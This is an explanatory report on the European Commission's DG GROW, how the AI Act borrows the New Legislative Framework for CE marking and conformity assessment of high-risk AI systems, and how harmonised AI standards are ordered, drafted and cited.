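# DG GROW, the European Commission's single market department, and its place in EU AI regulation

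## What DG GROW does, who runs it and whom to approach about AI

The Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs (DG GROW) is the European Commission's department for the single market, industry, and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). It is also responsible for the EU's general framework of product law, the common rules for selling products such as machines, toys and radios anywhere in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies that framework to high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's strictest requirements because of how they are used or because they are part of a regulated product.

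DG CNECT, not DG GROW, drafted the AI Act. DG CNECT is the Commission's digital policy department and hosts the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) and coordinates the Act's application. Two or more departments in Brussels can therefore be responsible for a single AI product, while a national authority checks it.

### How a directorate-general works

A directorate-general is roughly the Commission's version of a national ministry. A commissioner, who is a political appointee, sets its direction and answers for its policy. A director-general, a permanent official, runs it day to day and reports to the commissioner. Its officials draft proposals for EU laws, which the commissioners adopt together. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then amend the proposals and vote on them. Once a law is in force,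 the directorate-general writes guidance, prepares the detailed measures that the law leaves to the Commission, and monitors how the member states apply it.

Parliament also has a say in who becomes a commissioner, and it questions each candidate before the Commission takes office. Several committees, including those for the internal market, the environment and economic affairs, jointly questioned Stéphane Séjourné, now the commissioner responsible for DG GROW. Anna Cavazzini, who chairs the internal market committee, explained at the hearing that Parliament judges candidates on general competence, European commitment, personal independence and knowledge of the job. In the Council, DG GROW's natural counterpart is the permanent secretariat's unit for the internal market, industry, competition and intellectual property, listed as COMPET.1 in the Council of the EU's *Organisation chart* (2026).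 However, the Council negotiated the AI Act in its working party on telecommunications.

National authorities inspect shops and factories. DG GROW has no inspectors of its own, and its influence over those authorities is mostly indirect. Since 2020 it has met senior officials from national ministries in a taskforce on single market enforcement (SMET), where they try to remove concrete barriers to trade and movement between member states. SMET describes itself as a cooperative platform. The Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law, but otherwise it relies mostly on cooperation.

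### Four terms of product law

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For passenger lifts, such standards cover matters like door locks and emergency brakes. A notified body is an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, the procedures for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. A manufacturer uses the CE marking to declare that a product meets the EU laws that require the marking. For a lift, the installer fixes it inside the lift car. Market surveillance means that national authorities check products already on the market and can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall them, for example if a type of door lock is faulty.

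DG GROW is responsible for the rules that the installer, the notified body and the national authority all follow, but its officials need never see the lift. Most of these rules are built on a template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework (NLF).

### Mandate, money and origins

Under its official mandate, set out in the European Commission's *Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs*, DG GROW's first task is to uphold and manage the single market for goods and services. It also supports the competitiveness of European industry, works to reduce strategic dependencies in supply chains, and helps small firms to find funding and reach markets abroad. It leads the Commission's efforts on the "digitisation and decarbonisation" of industry. The mandate does not mention AI by name, and digitisation is the closest it comes. DG GROW's influence over AI comes from product law, so a reader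 of the mandate alone could easily miss it.

DG GROW manages the Single Market Programme, which pays for the governance of the single market; InvestEU, which uses public money to attract private investment; and parts of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It keeps control of policy in its support programmes but leaves most of the financial management to two executive agencies. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA) runs much of the support for innovation and small firms, and the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) runs other parts of the same programmes.

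DG GROW also supervises two regulatory agencies. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) implements EU law on chemicals, and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) registers trade marks and designs. Neither regulates AI, and DG GROW has no AI agency to which a company could apply for approval.

The European Commission's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), published on 16 June 2026, is the latest yearly account of the department's staff and spending. The Commission's *Management plan 2026* (2026), dated 19 March, covers the current year.

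When Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission took office in late 2014, it gave one commissioner a joint portfolio for the internal market, industry, entrepreneurship and SMEs, as EUbusiness reported at the time. The corresponding departments merged on 1 January 2015, when DG GROW replaced the Directorate-General for Enterprise and Industry, according to EU monitor's *Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs (GROW)* (2020), and took in much of the Directorate-General for Internal Market and Services. Pierre Delsaux, a deputy head of the internal market department, moved to DG GROW that month and took charge of modernising the single market, according to Digimedia's *Pierre Delsaux*.

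The merger brought the law on goods, which had developed in the enterprise department, into the same department as the law on services. It also made one department responsible for both promoting European industry and maintaining the safety rules that industry must obey, and these aims can conflict. The department's responsibilities have changed since. In early 2020 EU monitor still linked it to the Copernicus and Galileo space programmes, which now belong to the Commission's department for defence industry and space. Medical devices moved to the health department when Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission took office.

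### The units that matter for AI

Each DG GROW directorate has a letter and each unit inside it a number, so H.3 is the third unit of directorate H. In 2021 the Commission reorganised the department around the 14 "industrial ecosystems" (groups of related industries, such as construction or tourism) in its industrial strategy. CSR Europe's *DG GROW renovates its internal structure* described four directorates organised this way, with construction and machinery in directorate H.

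A second reorganisation took effect on 1 May 2025. MLex's *EU Commission's internal market arm reshuffle effective tomorrow* (2025) reported that it was meant to fit the department to the EU's new competitiveness agenda. The reorganisation created a directorate to coordinate work on competitiveness and another for compliance and responsible business practices, whose work includes technology policy and foreign subsidies. For questions about AI in products, directorate H is a better contact than the new compliance directorate.

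EUmatrix, a directory of EU officials, lists construction, machinery and standardisation as directorate H's subjects. Some directory entries may predate the 2025 reorganisation, so their unit numbers need checking. Directorate H still existed in November 2025, half a year after the reorganisation, when its unit H.4 opened a public consultation on revising the NLF.

The Standards Policy unit is the first to approach about AI, because much of what the AI Act requires in practice depends on harmonised standards. It was numbered H.3 before the reorganisation, according to Tenderinfo, a directory of public tenders, and still had that number in March 2026. According to Digital SME's *Deputy Head of Unit*, it coordinates the EU's rules on standardisation and ensures that standards bodies develop the standards EU policy needs, particularly for the green and digital transitions. Guillaume Roty has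 led the unit since July 2025. He trained as an engineer and came from DG GROW's public investments unit, after working in the competition department and as the Commission's spokesperson in France, according to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile*. His deputy, Mattias Bergdahl, previously worked on international cooperation in telecoms and digital policy.

A maker of industrial robots would more likely deal with Machinery and Equipment, which was unit H.2 in February 2026. EUmatrix lists Mehdi Hocine under that unit. The unit covers machines whose safety may depend on software, including software that learns from data, so its work overlaps with the AI Act, though it does not administer that law.

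H.4 works on the general template for product laws, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). Its consultation, which ran until early February 2026, asked how a reform of the NLF should deal with digitalisation, circularity (the reuse and repair of products) and the burden of regulation, according to LexisNexis' *Commission launches consultation on New Legislative Framework revision*. A change to the NLF can affect every product law that follows it, so this is probably where DG GROW can influence AI products most widely without changing the AI Act.

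DG GROW is also reviewing the Market Surveillance Regulation, which gives national authorities their common powers. It commissioned a survey, which is reproduced in EPF's *MSR Evaluation and Impact Assessment* (2026), the reply from the European Panel Federation, a trade body for makers of wood-based panels. In a briefing for members of Parliament, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained that the reviews of the NLF, market surveillance and standardisation together make up what the Commission calls the European Product Act.

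Units' numbers change with each reorganisation, but their subjects change less, so a letter addressed to "the unit for standards policy" is more likely to reach the right people than one addressed to H.3.

### The leadership in December 2026

Stéphane Séjourné, Executive Vice-President for Prosperity and Industrial Strategy, is responsible for DG GROW. He has held the post since 2024, after a few months as France's minister for Europe and foreign affairs, according to the European Commission's profile, *Stéphane Séjourné*. As Executive Vice-President, he guides the Commission's work on productivity and competitiveness across several fields, from research to trade and financial markets. The Commission separately gives him the portfolio for industry, SMEs and the single market, which puts DG GROW under him. He is not responsible for AI policy, which DG CNECT handles under another Executive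 Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen.

On a visit to Luxembourg in September 2026, Séjourné called for European industry to become more competitive, innovative and resilient, and the talks focused on cutting administrative burdens (RTL Lëtzebuerg, *Visitt vun EU-Industriekommissär*, 2026). With these priorities, he is likely to be receptive to companies that find the product rules too heavy, but he may be harder to persuade of the need for stricter checks on AI in products.

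Kerstin Jorna, a German official, has been Director-General since April 2020, according to *We need global transition champions!*, an interview with her by the German industry federation BDI. She still held the post in the summer of 2026, when Delphi Forum's *Kerstin Jorna* listed her as a speaker under that title. Her earlier Commission posts covered intellectual property, innovation and standards, and single market policy, according to Bruegel's *Kerstin Jorna*, and from December 2016 she was a deputy head of the economic and financial affairs department.

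In December 2025 Jorna had three deputies, Hubert Gambs, Maive Rute and Valère Moutarlier, but two of them left in 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission appoints new director to DG Budget* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement on 20 January that Gambs would become a deputy head of the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers (DG JUST). He left in February. DG JUST is responsible for general consumer product safety, a related subject. Rute left on 1 September to return to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, where she had previously been a deputy head, according to era.gv.at's *Commission appoints Maive Rute as Deputy Director-General of the Joint Research Centre* (2026).

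Rute's departure matters more for AI. Her post carried the title of Chief Standardisation Officer, as EUmatrix's *Maive Rute* shows, and its holder speaks for the Commission on standards at a more senior level than a head of unit. Anyone using an older list of names should check who holds both posts before writing to them. For technical questions about AI standards, Roty's unit is the safer first contact.

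Moutarlier, the deputy who stayed, is Deputy Director-General for European Industry and Decarbonisation, according to nucleareurope's *Valère Moutarlier*. A lawyer by training, he joined the old enterprise department in 2003 and later led the team that set up Copernicus. His brief centres on clean industry, so he is not the obvious person to ask about an AI system.

The EU also has a special envoy for industrial AI, who set out a blueprint at the end of November 2026 for using AI in the industries where it is most promising, EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The blueprint overlaps with DG GROW's task of digitising industry, but it is about growth, so a manufacturer unsure whether its product is lawful needs to ask someone other than the envoy.

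### Who handles what

It usually helps to start with the product and ask about the AI afterwards. A firm that builds a learning system into a lift would ask DG GROW about lift law and DG CNECT about the AI Act. If it needs a certificate, it must go to a notified body, because neither department issues one. On DG GROW's website, the European Commission's *Sectors* covers radio equipment under electrical engineering and has a separate heading for mechanical engineering. DG GROW is also responsible for toys and lifts.

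Complaints about a particular product go to the national market surveillance authority. General-purpose AI models are the main exception, since the AI Office supervises their providers directly from Brussels.

Commission officials in management posts publish information on and minutes of all their meetings with interest representatives, so a company that meets Jorna or Roty should expect its name and the subject of the meeting to be made public.

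| Matter | Whom to approach |
|---|---|
| The AI Act in general | DG CNECT |
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Office, in DG CNECT |
| Machinery | DG GROW, Machinery and Equipment unit |
| Toys, lifts and radio equipment | DG GROW |
| The system of harmonised standards | DG GROW, Standards Policy unit |
| The NLF | DG GROW, unit H.4 |
| EU rules on market surveillance | DG GROW |
| Medical devices | DG SANTE, the health and food safety department |
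| General consumer product safety | DG JUST |
| Enforcement against a product on sale | The national market surveillance authority |

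## How a high-risk AI system gets its CE marking, and why the AI Act works this way

Manufacturers put the CE marking on their own products, without a public authority granting it. For most high-risk AI systems, the company that builds the system examines it, declares it lawful and adds the marking. The AI Act takes this arrangement from DG GROW's New Legislative Framework (NLF).

### The sequence in the NLF

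The EU adopted the two main acts of the NLF on the same day in July 2008. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is a template of definitions, duties and procedures that lawmakers can copy into laws on products such as lifts or toys, and can adapt where a sector needs something different. A lift maker therefore follows the lift law, not the Decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) applies directly. It sets the general principles of the CE marking and governs accreditation, the official check that a testing or certification body is competent. According to the European Commission (2025), the framework is now the model for 30 EU laws.

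A product law first sets essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve but leave the technical means open. For example, a law might require lift doors to stay shut between floors without prescribing a particular lock. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. A manufacturer who follows them gets a presumption of conformity, but may instead prove compliance in another way.

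The manufacturer then assesses the product and compiles a technical file with the design, the risk analysis and the test results. The amount of outside checking depends on which of eight assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, lawmakers have chosen for that type of product. Under module A the manufacturer does everything itself. Under module B a notified body examines the product's design, often on a specimen, and under module H it audits the manufacturer's quality system. Lawmakers have to match the module to the risk and avoid one that is more burdensome than the risk justifies.

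Notified bodies have to show that they are competent, usually through accreditation. Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which may not make a profit, compete with the bodies it checks or own shares in them. Its counterparts in other countries evaluate it. A member state can select notified bodies without accreditation, but it must then send the Commission and the other member states documents proving that they are competent.

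Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, a single document covering every EU law that requires such a declaration for the product, and affixes the CE marking. Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may do this, and the manufacturer thereby takes responsibility for the product's conformity. Member states must penalise misuse of the marking and may impose criminal penalties in serious cases. Many consumers do not know what the marking means, one of the shortcomings the Commission wants to correct in its revision of the NLF.

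### The same steps in the AI Act

In the AI Act, the "provider" takes the manufacturer's place. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

| Step in the NLF | AI Act | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity |
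| Manufacturer's duties | Articles 16 and 17 | A list of the provider's duties, including a quality management system |
| Notified bodies | Articles 28 to 39 | How member states designate and monitor them |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Which procedure applies to which system |
| Declaration of conformity | Article 47 | A machine-readable declaration, which the provider keeps for ten years |
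| CE marking | Article 48 | A visible marking, or a digital one for a system supplied digitally |

The requirements follow the NLF's habit of stating results. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure.

Software changes after sale more often than lifts do, so Article 43 also covers updates. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 49 also requires many providers to register their systems in an EU database, a step that is not in the 2008 template.

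The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the rules on notified bodies in July 2026. A body that applies for designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now submit a single application, provided the product law has a procedure for this. The Omnibus also added a list of codes for the types of AI that a notified body may assess. The stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, have no code except for three biometric ones: remote identification, categorisation of people and emotion recognition.

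### A CV-screening system, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Point 4 of Annex III, on employment, covers recruitment, so the system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts software from this classification if it does not materially influence a decision, such as a tool that only converts CVs into a common format. The ranking software does not qualify for the exemption because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

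The provider first looks for risks and reduces them, as Article 9 requires. For example, past hiring data may lead the software to mark down women with career breaks or applicants over fifty. Article 10 also requires the provider to examine its training data for bias. To test for ethnic bias, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a, also added by the Omnibus, permits the use of such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider may not pass the data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

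The provider then writes the technical documentation and the instructions for employers, builds in logging, and designs the system so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it. A small firm may use a simplified documentation form. If the software runs on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will receive.

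The next step is the assessment. For a CV-screening system, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", a procedure set out in four short points in the European Union's *Annex VI* (2024). The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the planned post-sale monitoring match the documentation. Nobody outside the company takes part, whether or not the company has followed a harmonised standard.

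The provider signs the declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking, registers the system and can then start selling it. At this point, no authority, notified body or job applicant has seen the technical file. These duties begin in December 2027, and a version already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

An employer can become a provider without meaning to. If it adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be changed into a high-risk system.

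### When a biometric system needs an outside examiner

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a database. It falls under point 1 of Annex III, the only one of the annex's eight points that may require a notified body.

According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or if it has applied common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A provider must go to a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied only part of a standard or none of it, or if it has not applied common specifications that exist. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction,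 the notified body examines the restricted part.

The danger to a passer-by in the station is the same in all these cases. The rule makes sense only if a good standard is precise enough for a company to judge itself by, so that an outside examiner is needed mainly where no such standard exists. As more standards for AI appear, fewer biometric systems will need an outside examiner.

The notified body's procedure, set out in Annex VII, is much more thorough than the one in Annex VI. The body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can inspect the training data, demand further tests and, as a last resort, obtain access to the model. After approval, it carries out periodic audits. Providers may choose any notified body, unless the system will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, in which case a market surveillance authority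 acts as the notified body.

The Commission could extend outside assessment to CV screening without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it adopt a delegated act that subjects systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to all or part of the Annex VII procedure. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

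### Why the Commission chose product law

In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission already aimed to avoid assessing the same product twice. It planned to place checks on AI inside "the conformity assessment mechanisms that already exist" for products, as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Machines, toys and medical devices could all contain AI, and each had its own law and procedure. The April 2021 proposal followed this plan by using the NLF template. Because the AI Act and the toy law share the same basic definitions and procedures, a toymaker can deal with both in one assessment.

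The EU's legal powers also favoured regulating AI systems as products. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the single market works. The EU has no equally general power to legislate on fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, cites Article 114 as a legal basis, together with Article 16, which concerns personal data. A law that sets the conditions for selling AI systems fits Article 114 well, and it spares companies from having to follow different AI laws in each member state. A general charter of rights against automated decisions would have been harder to justify on the same basis.

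This approach also had practical appeal because every member state already had authorities for checking products, a network of notified bodies was in place, and manufacturers in many industries knew the procedures. A new licensing agency for AI would have had to recruit all its staff.

The impact assessment published with the proposal compared several options, including a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector and mandatory requirements for all AI. The Commission preferred a single law for all sectors, with binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It left most assessment to providers because few people yet knew how to audit AI. Recital 125 of the final Act gives a similar reason for limiting outside assessment at first. It says certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks of AI are different, which comes close to conceding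 the main objection to the whole model.

DG GROW influenced this work mostly through the template. When DG CNECT adopted the template, it also took on choices that officials had made years earlier with physical goods in mind.

### How well product law protects rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft Act in 2021, and Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have since made related criticisms. They argue that product safety law suits physical hazards better than harms to rights, and that self-assessment is a weak safeguard.

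Compliance is harder to test when the risk is discrimination than when it is mechanical failure. An engineer can measure the load at which a lift's brake slips, and experts can agree on a safe figure. Whether a ranking of job applicants is discriminatory depends on the job, who applied, national law and sometimes a court's view of what justifies an unequal result. A company can document all its tests carefully and still have no agreed threshold to test against. It also has a commercial interest in passing its own product, and rejected applicants seldom learn enough to contradict it.

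Jacobs and colleagues also object that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment, whereas Annex VII provides for repeated audits that could detect whether a system becomes more biased over time. If CV-screening software favours men, for example, employers hire more men, and a later version trained on those hires may favour men even more. A provider that uses Annex VI must still monitor its system after the sale, but no outsider regularly checks whether it does so properly. Their comparison of the two annexes is correct, although all four, who write in a personal capacity, work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits outside assessors and has an obvious interest in more outside assessment.

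Sending every CV-screening system to a notified body would make it harder for a company to skip the compliance work altogether, but other problems would remain. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, an arrangement that other scholars have criticised, and the European Commission lists "inadequate practices of notified bodies" among the problems that its NLF revision should address. A notified body, like the provider, would also have no agreed threshold for discrimination.

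The Act contains safeguards that product law normally lacks. Article 27 requires certain deployers (the organisations that use a system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result and what they will do about it, and notify the market surveillance authority of the outcome. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that screens CVs with AI must therefore do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer need not, so Article 27 does not resolve the critics' objection for much of the recruitment market. Since the Omnibus, deployers may also reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment, which saves work but may encourage them to treat discrimination as a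 data protection issue.

Article 77 is more useful in the CV example. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, see the documentation the Act requires when they need it for their work. If several older applicants complain about the same software, an equality body can ask to see how the provider tested it for age bias. Since July 2026 the request goes to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider if necessary. If the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a technical test.

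Defenders of the model can also point out that the Act does not have to protect rights on its own, because discrimination law and data protection law still apply to the employer. Article 86 also lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it. On this view, product law contributes evidence. Before the Act, a company could sell ranking software without recording how it had chosen its training data or whether it had compared results for men and women. This is probably the best case for the model, and it is a good one, but it supports the duty to keep a file much better than it supports letting the company be the only one to read that file before the product goes on sale. The file may never leave the company unless an applicant complains or an authority takes an interest.

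### The parts of the Act that do not follow the model

Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. No assessment or CE marking can make these uses lawful. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibition has also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system is not meant to produce such images still breaks the rule if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

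The AI Act also places duties on deployers, such as an employer who uses an AI system, whereas New Legislative Framework (NLF) laws normally regulate those who make and sell a product. The transparency rules in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so the provider of a simple customer service chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

General-purpose AI models are covered by separate rules in Articles 51 to 56. Their providers keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks. They do not need a notified body or a CE marking. They can rely on a code of practice to show compliance but, unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

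Both regimes can apply to one product. If a CV-screening system runs on another company's general-purpose model, the model's provider follows the rules for models and the software company carries out the Annex VI assessment. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both, but the company still carries out the assessment itself.

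## How the Commission orders technical standards for AI and accepts them

The AI Act, like other product laws, leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards written by three private organisations. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications.

As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC are known to have published only one of the standards the Commission ordered for the AI Act, a standard on quality management. There is no sign that the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the step that would give it legal effect.

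### The request

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out the procedure for ordering standards. Each year the Commission announces which standards it intends to order, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. It then drafts a request stating what each standard must contain and when it is due. It consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. A committee of member states votes on the draft before the Commission adopts it.

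DG GROW's Standards Policy unit manages this procedure for all product laws, and the department responsible for each law provides expertise on the subject. For AI, that department is DG CNECT, where the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit follows the work.

The Commission adopted its AI request, Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215, on 22 May 2023. It addressed the request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and listed ten subjects:

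- risk management
- the quality and governance of data
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

The standards were due by 30 April 2025. The Commission requested them more than a year before the AI Act became law to give the engineers a head start, but the engineers then had to write standards for a text that legislators were still changing. In 2025 the Commission amended the request to match the final Act and moved the deadline to the end of August, but CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline and the new one.

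A standards body has one month to accept or refuse a request. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, may make that decision or vote to adopt the finished standard. The change mattered most for ETSI, which has companies as direct members. An opinion published by the European Commission (2023) described the change as a minimal check to safeguard EU interests, and noted that organisations from outside Europe could still take part in the drafting.

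### Drafting, enquiry and vote

CEN and CENELEC gave the AI request to JTC 21, the joint committee on artificial intelligence they set up in 2021. National bodies send experts to its working groups, most of them volunteers whose employers pay for their time. The experts try to reach consensus, which takes longer than a majority vote but makes industry more likely to use the result.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft, and the committee works through the comments. A second, formal vote then decides whether to publish. Once a harmonised standard is published, the national bodies must withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

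EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first AI standard to get through this process. Working group 2 of JTC 21 drafted it, and the enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the due date in CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025). A week earlier, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had announced an exceptional and temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry on a standard went well, they would publish it without a formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. They hoped to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

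The shortcut saves months, but it weakens the enquiry. If a consumer group or a small firm finds a serious fault in a draft, companies may already be building products around the faulty version by the time the committee corrects it. EN 18286 still seems to have gone through a formal vote, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The standard had been published by the end of July, and CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard to support the Act. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector.

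### Assessment and citation

The Commission and the standards bodies next assess whether the document fulfils the request. In practice, outside consultants also review drafts for the Commission. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal "without delay". It can also publish the reference with a restriction that excludes a weak part of the standard. If a member state or the European Parliament later objects, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

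A product built to a standard gets the presumption of conformity only if the standard has been cited. A market surveillance authority that doubts the product then has to show why it falls short of the law. If the standard has not been cited, the manufacturer has to show that the product complies.

In June, CEN's own record listed EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, calls it a harmonised standard that entered into force on 14 October 2026, but "in force" is misleading because European standards are voluntary. A company should check that the Official Journal lists the standard's reference before relying on it. Even if the reference is there, the standard would help only with quality management. A company that sells CV-screening software would still have no harmonised standard for checking its training data for bias against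 older applicants.

The requirements apply whether or not a cited standard exists. Without one, the provider must describe in its technical documentation how it has met each requirement and list any other standards it used. These might include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or EN 18286, even if it has not been cited. Both can serve as evidence, but neither gives the provider a presumption of conformity. Large companies have compliance departments to write this justification, but a firm of ten people probably has to hire a consultant and cannot be sure an authority will accept the result.

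### Why the high-risk rules start later

The Act's original timetable was based on the standards being ready before the rules applied. The rules for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. By autumn 2025 it was clear that companies would have to comply with the Annex III rules before the standards were ready.

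In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start date of the AI Act's high-risk rules should depend on when standards were ready. The Annex III rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and the rules for AI in products twelve months after, with a final date for each. Parliament and the Council rejected this condition and kept the final dates. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI in products from 2 August 2028.

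Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but they no longer have protection if the standards are late again. If JTC 21 finished all the standards by the end of 2026, the Commission would have eleven months to assess and cite them before the Annex III rules begin, and companies would have to adapt their systems in the same period. That schedule is tight, and the committee has already missed two deadlines.

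Nobody in JTC 21 had the power to delay an EU law, but the committee's slow progress led Parliament and the Council to do so. In the meantime, job applicants go without the protection the Act was due to give them in 2026.

### Two court rulings

The legal status of harmonised standards has changed since the EU wrote the 2012 Regulation, mainly because of two judgments of the Court of Justice.

The first concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The floors cracked, and the builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. In October 2016 the Court ruled in *James Elliott* that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. Private engineers had written the text, but the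 Commission had ordered it, supervised it and given it legal effect.

The Commission then had good reason to read standards more closely before citing them. DIGITALEUROPE, the trade body for digital technology companies, complained in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) that the changes after *James Elliott*, together with new requirements in the Vademecum, the Commission's handbook on standardisation, had caused significant delays and uncertainty. It thinks the 2012 Regulation works well enough and blames the way the Commission's implementation of it has evolved. This may well be true of machinery or radio equipment, but it explains much less of the delay in AI, where the drafts were late before the Commission had anything to cite.

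The second case concerned access to standards, which standards bodies sell to help fund their work. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must be able to find out what the law requires.

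Free access to harmonised standards is hard to argue against, but the standards bodies would then need public money or higher fees from their members to pay for drafting. Higher fees would discourage the small firms that already struggle to take part.

### Why the system is slow and who takes part

The Commission's evaluation of the 2012 Regulation, published in July 2025, drew attention to how slowly the standards that the Commission orders were still being developed. Speeding them up had been one of the Regulation's specific aims (Product Compliance Institute, *EU*, 2025). According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, delays in standard-setting are number five on the "Terrible Ten", the Commission's list of the worst barriers in the single market. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) considers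 the Regulation largely a success but says it has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

Writing standards is slow partly because the experts involved have other jobs and must seek consensus. AI standards are also difficult because there was less established practice to write down than for lift doors, and because several of the ten subjects involve fundamental rights as well as engineering.

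The Regulation requires the standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" participation by small firms, consumers and other groups. It suggests ways for national bodies to help small firms, such as free access to drafts and reduced fees. These measures make it cheaper to join a committee, but firms must still pay for an engineer's time over several years of meetings. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on European drafts, but the national bodies vote on them. Large companies can afford to send people to every meeting, so they have more influence over the text.

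Consumer organisations want public authorities to take more control. BEUC, the European consumer federation, asks the EU in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) not to use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It also wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of proposals, to check that new product laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, has called for a permanent body inside the Commission.

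Industry defends company-led drafting, arguing that the engineers who make the products know what can be built and tested. The German industry federation BDI takes a moderate position in *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), asking the EU to keep the system's strengths and fix particular weaknesses.

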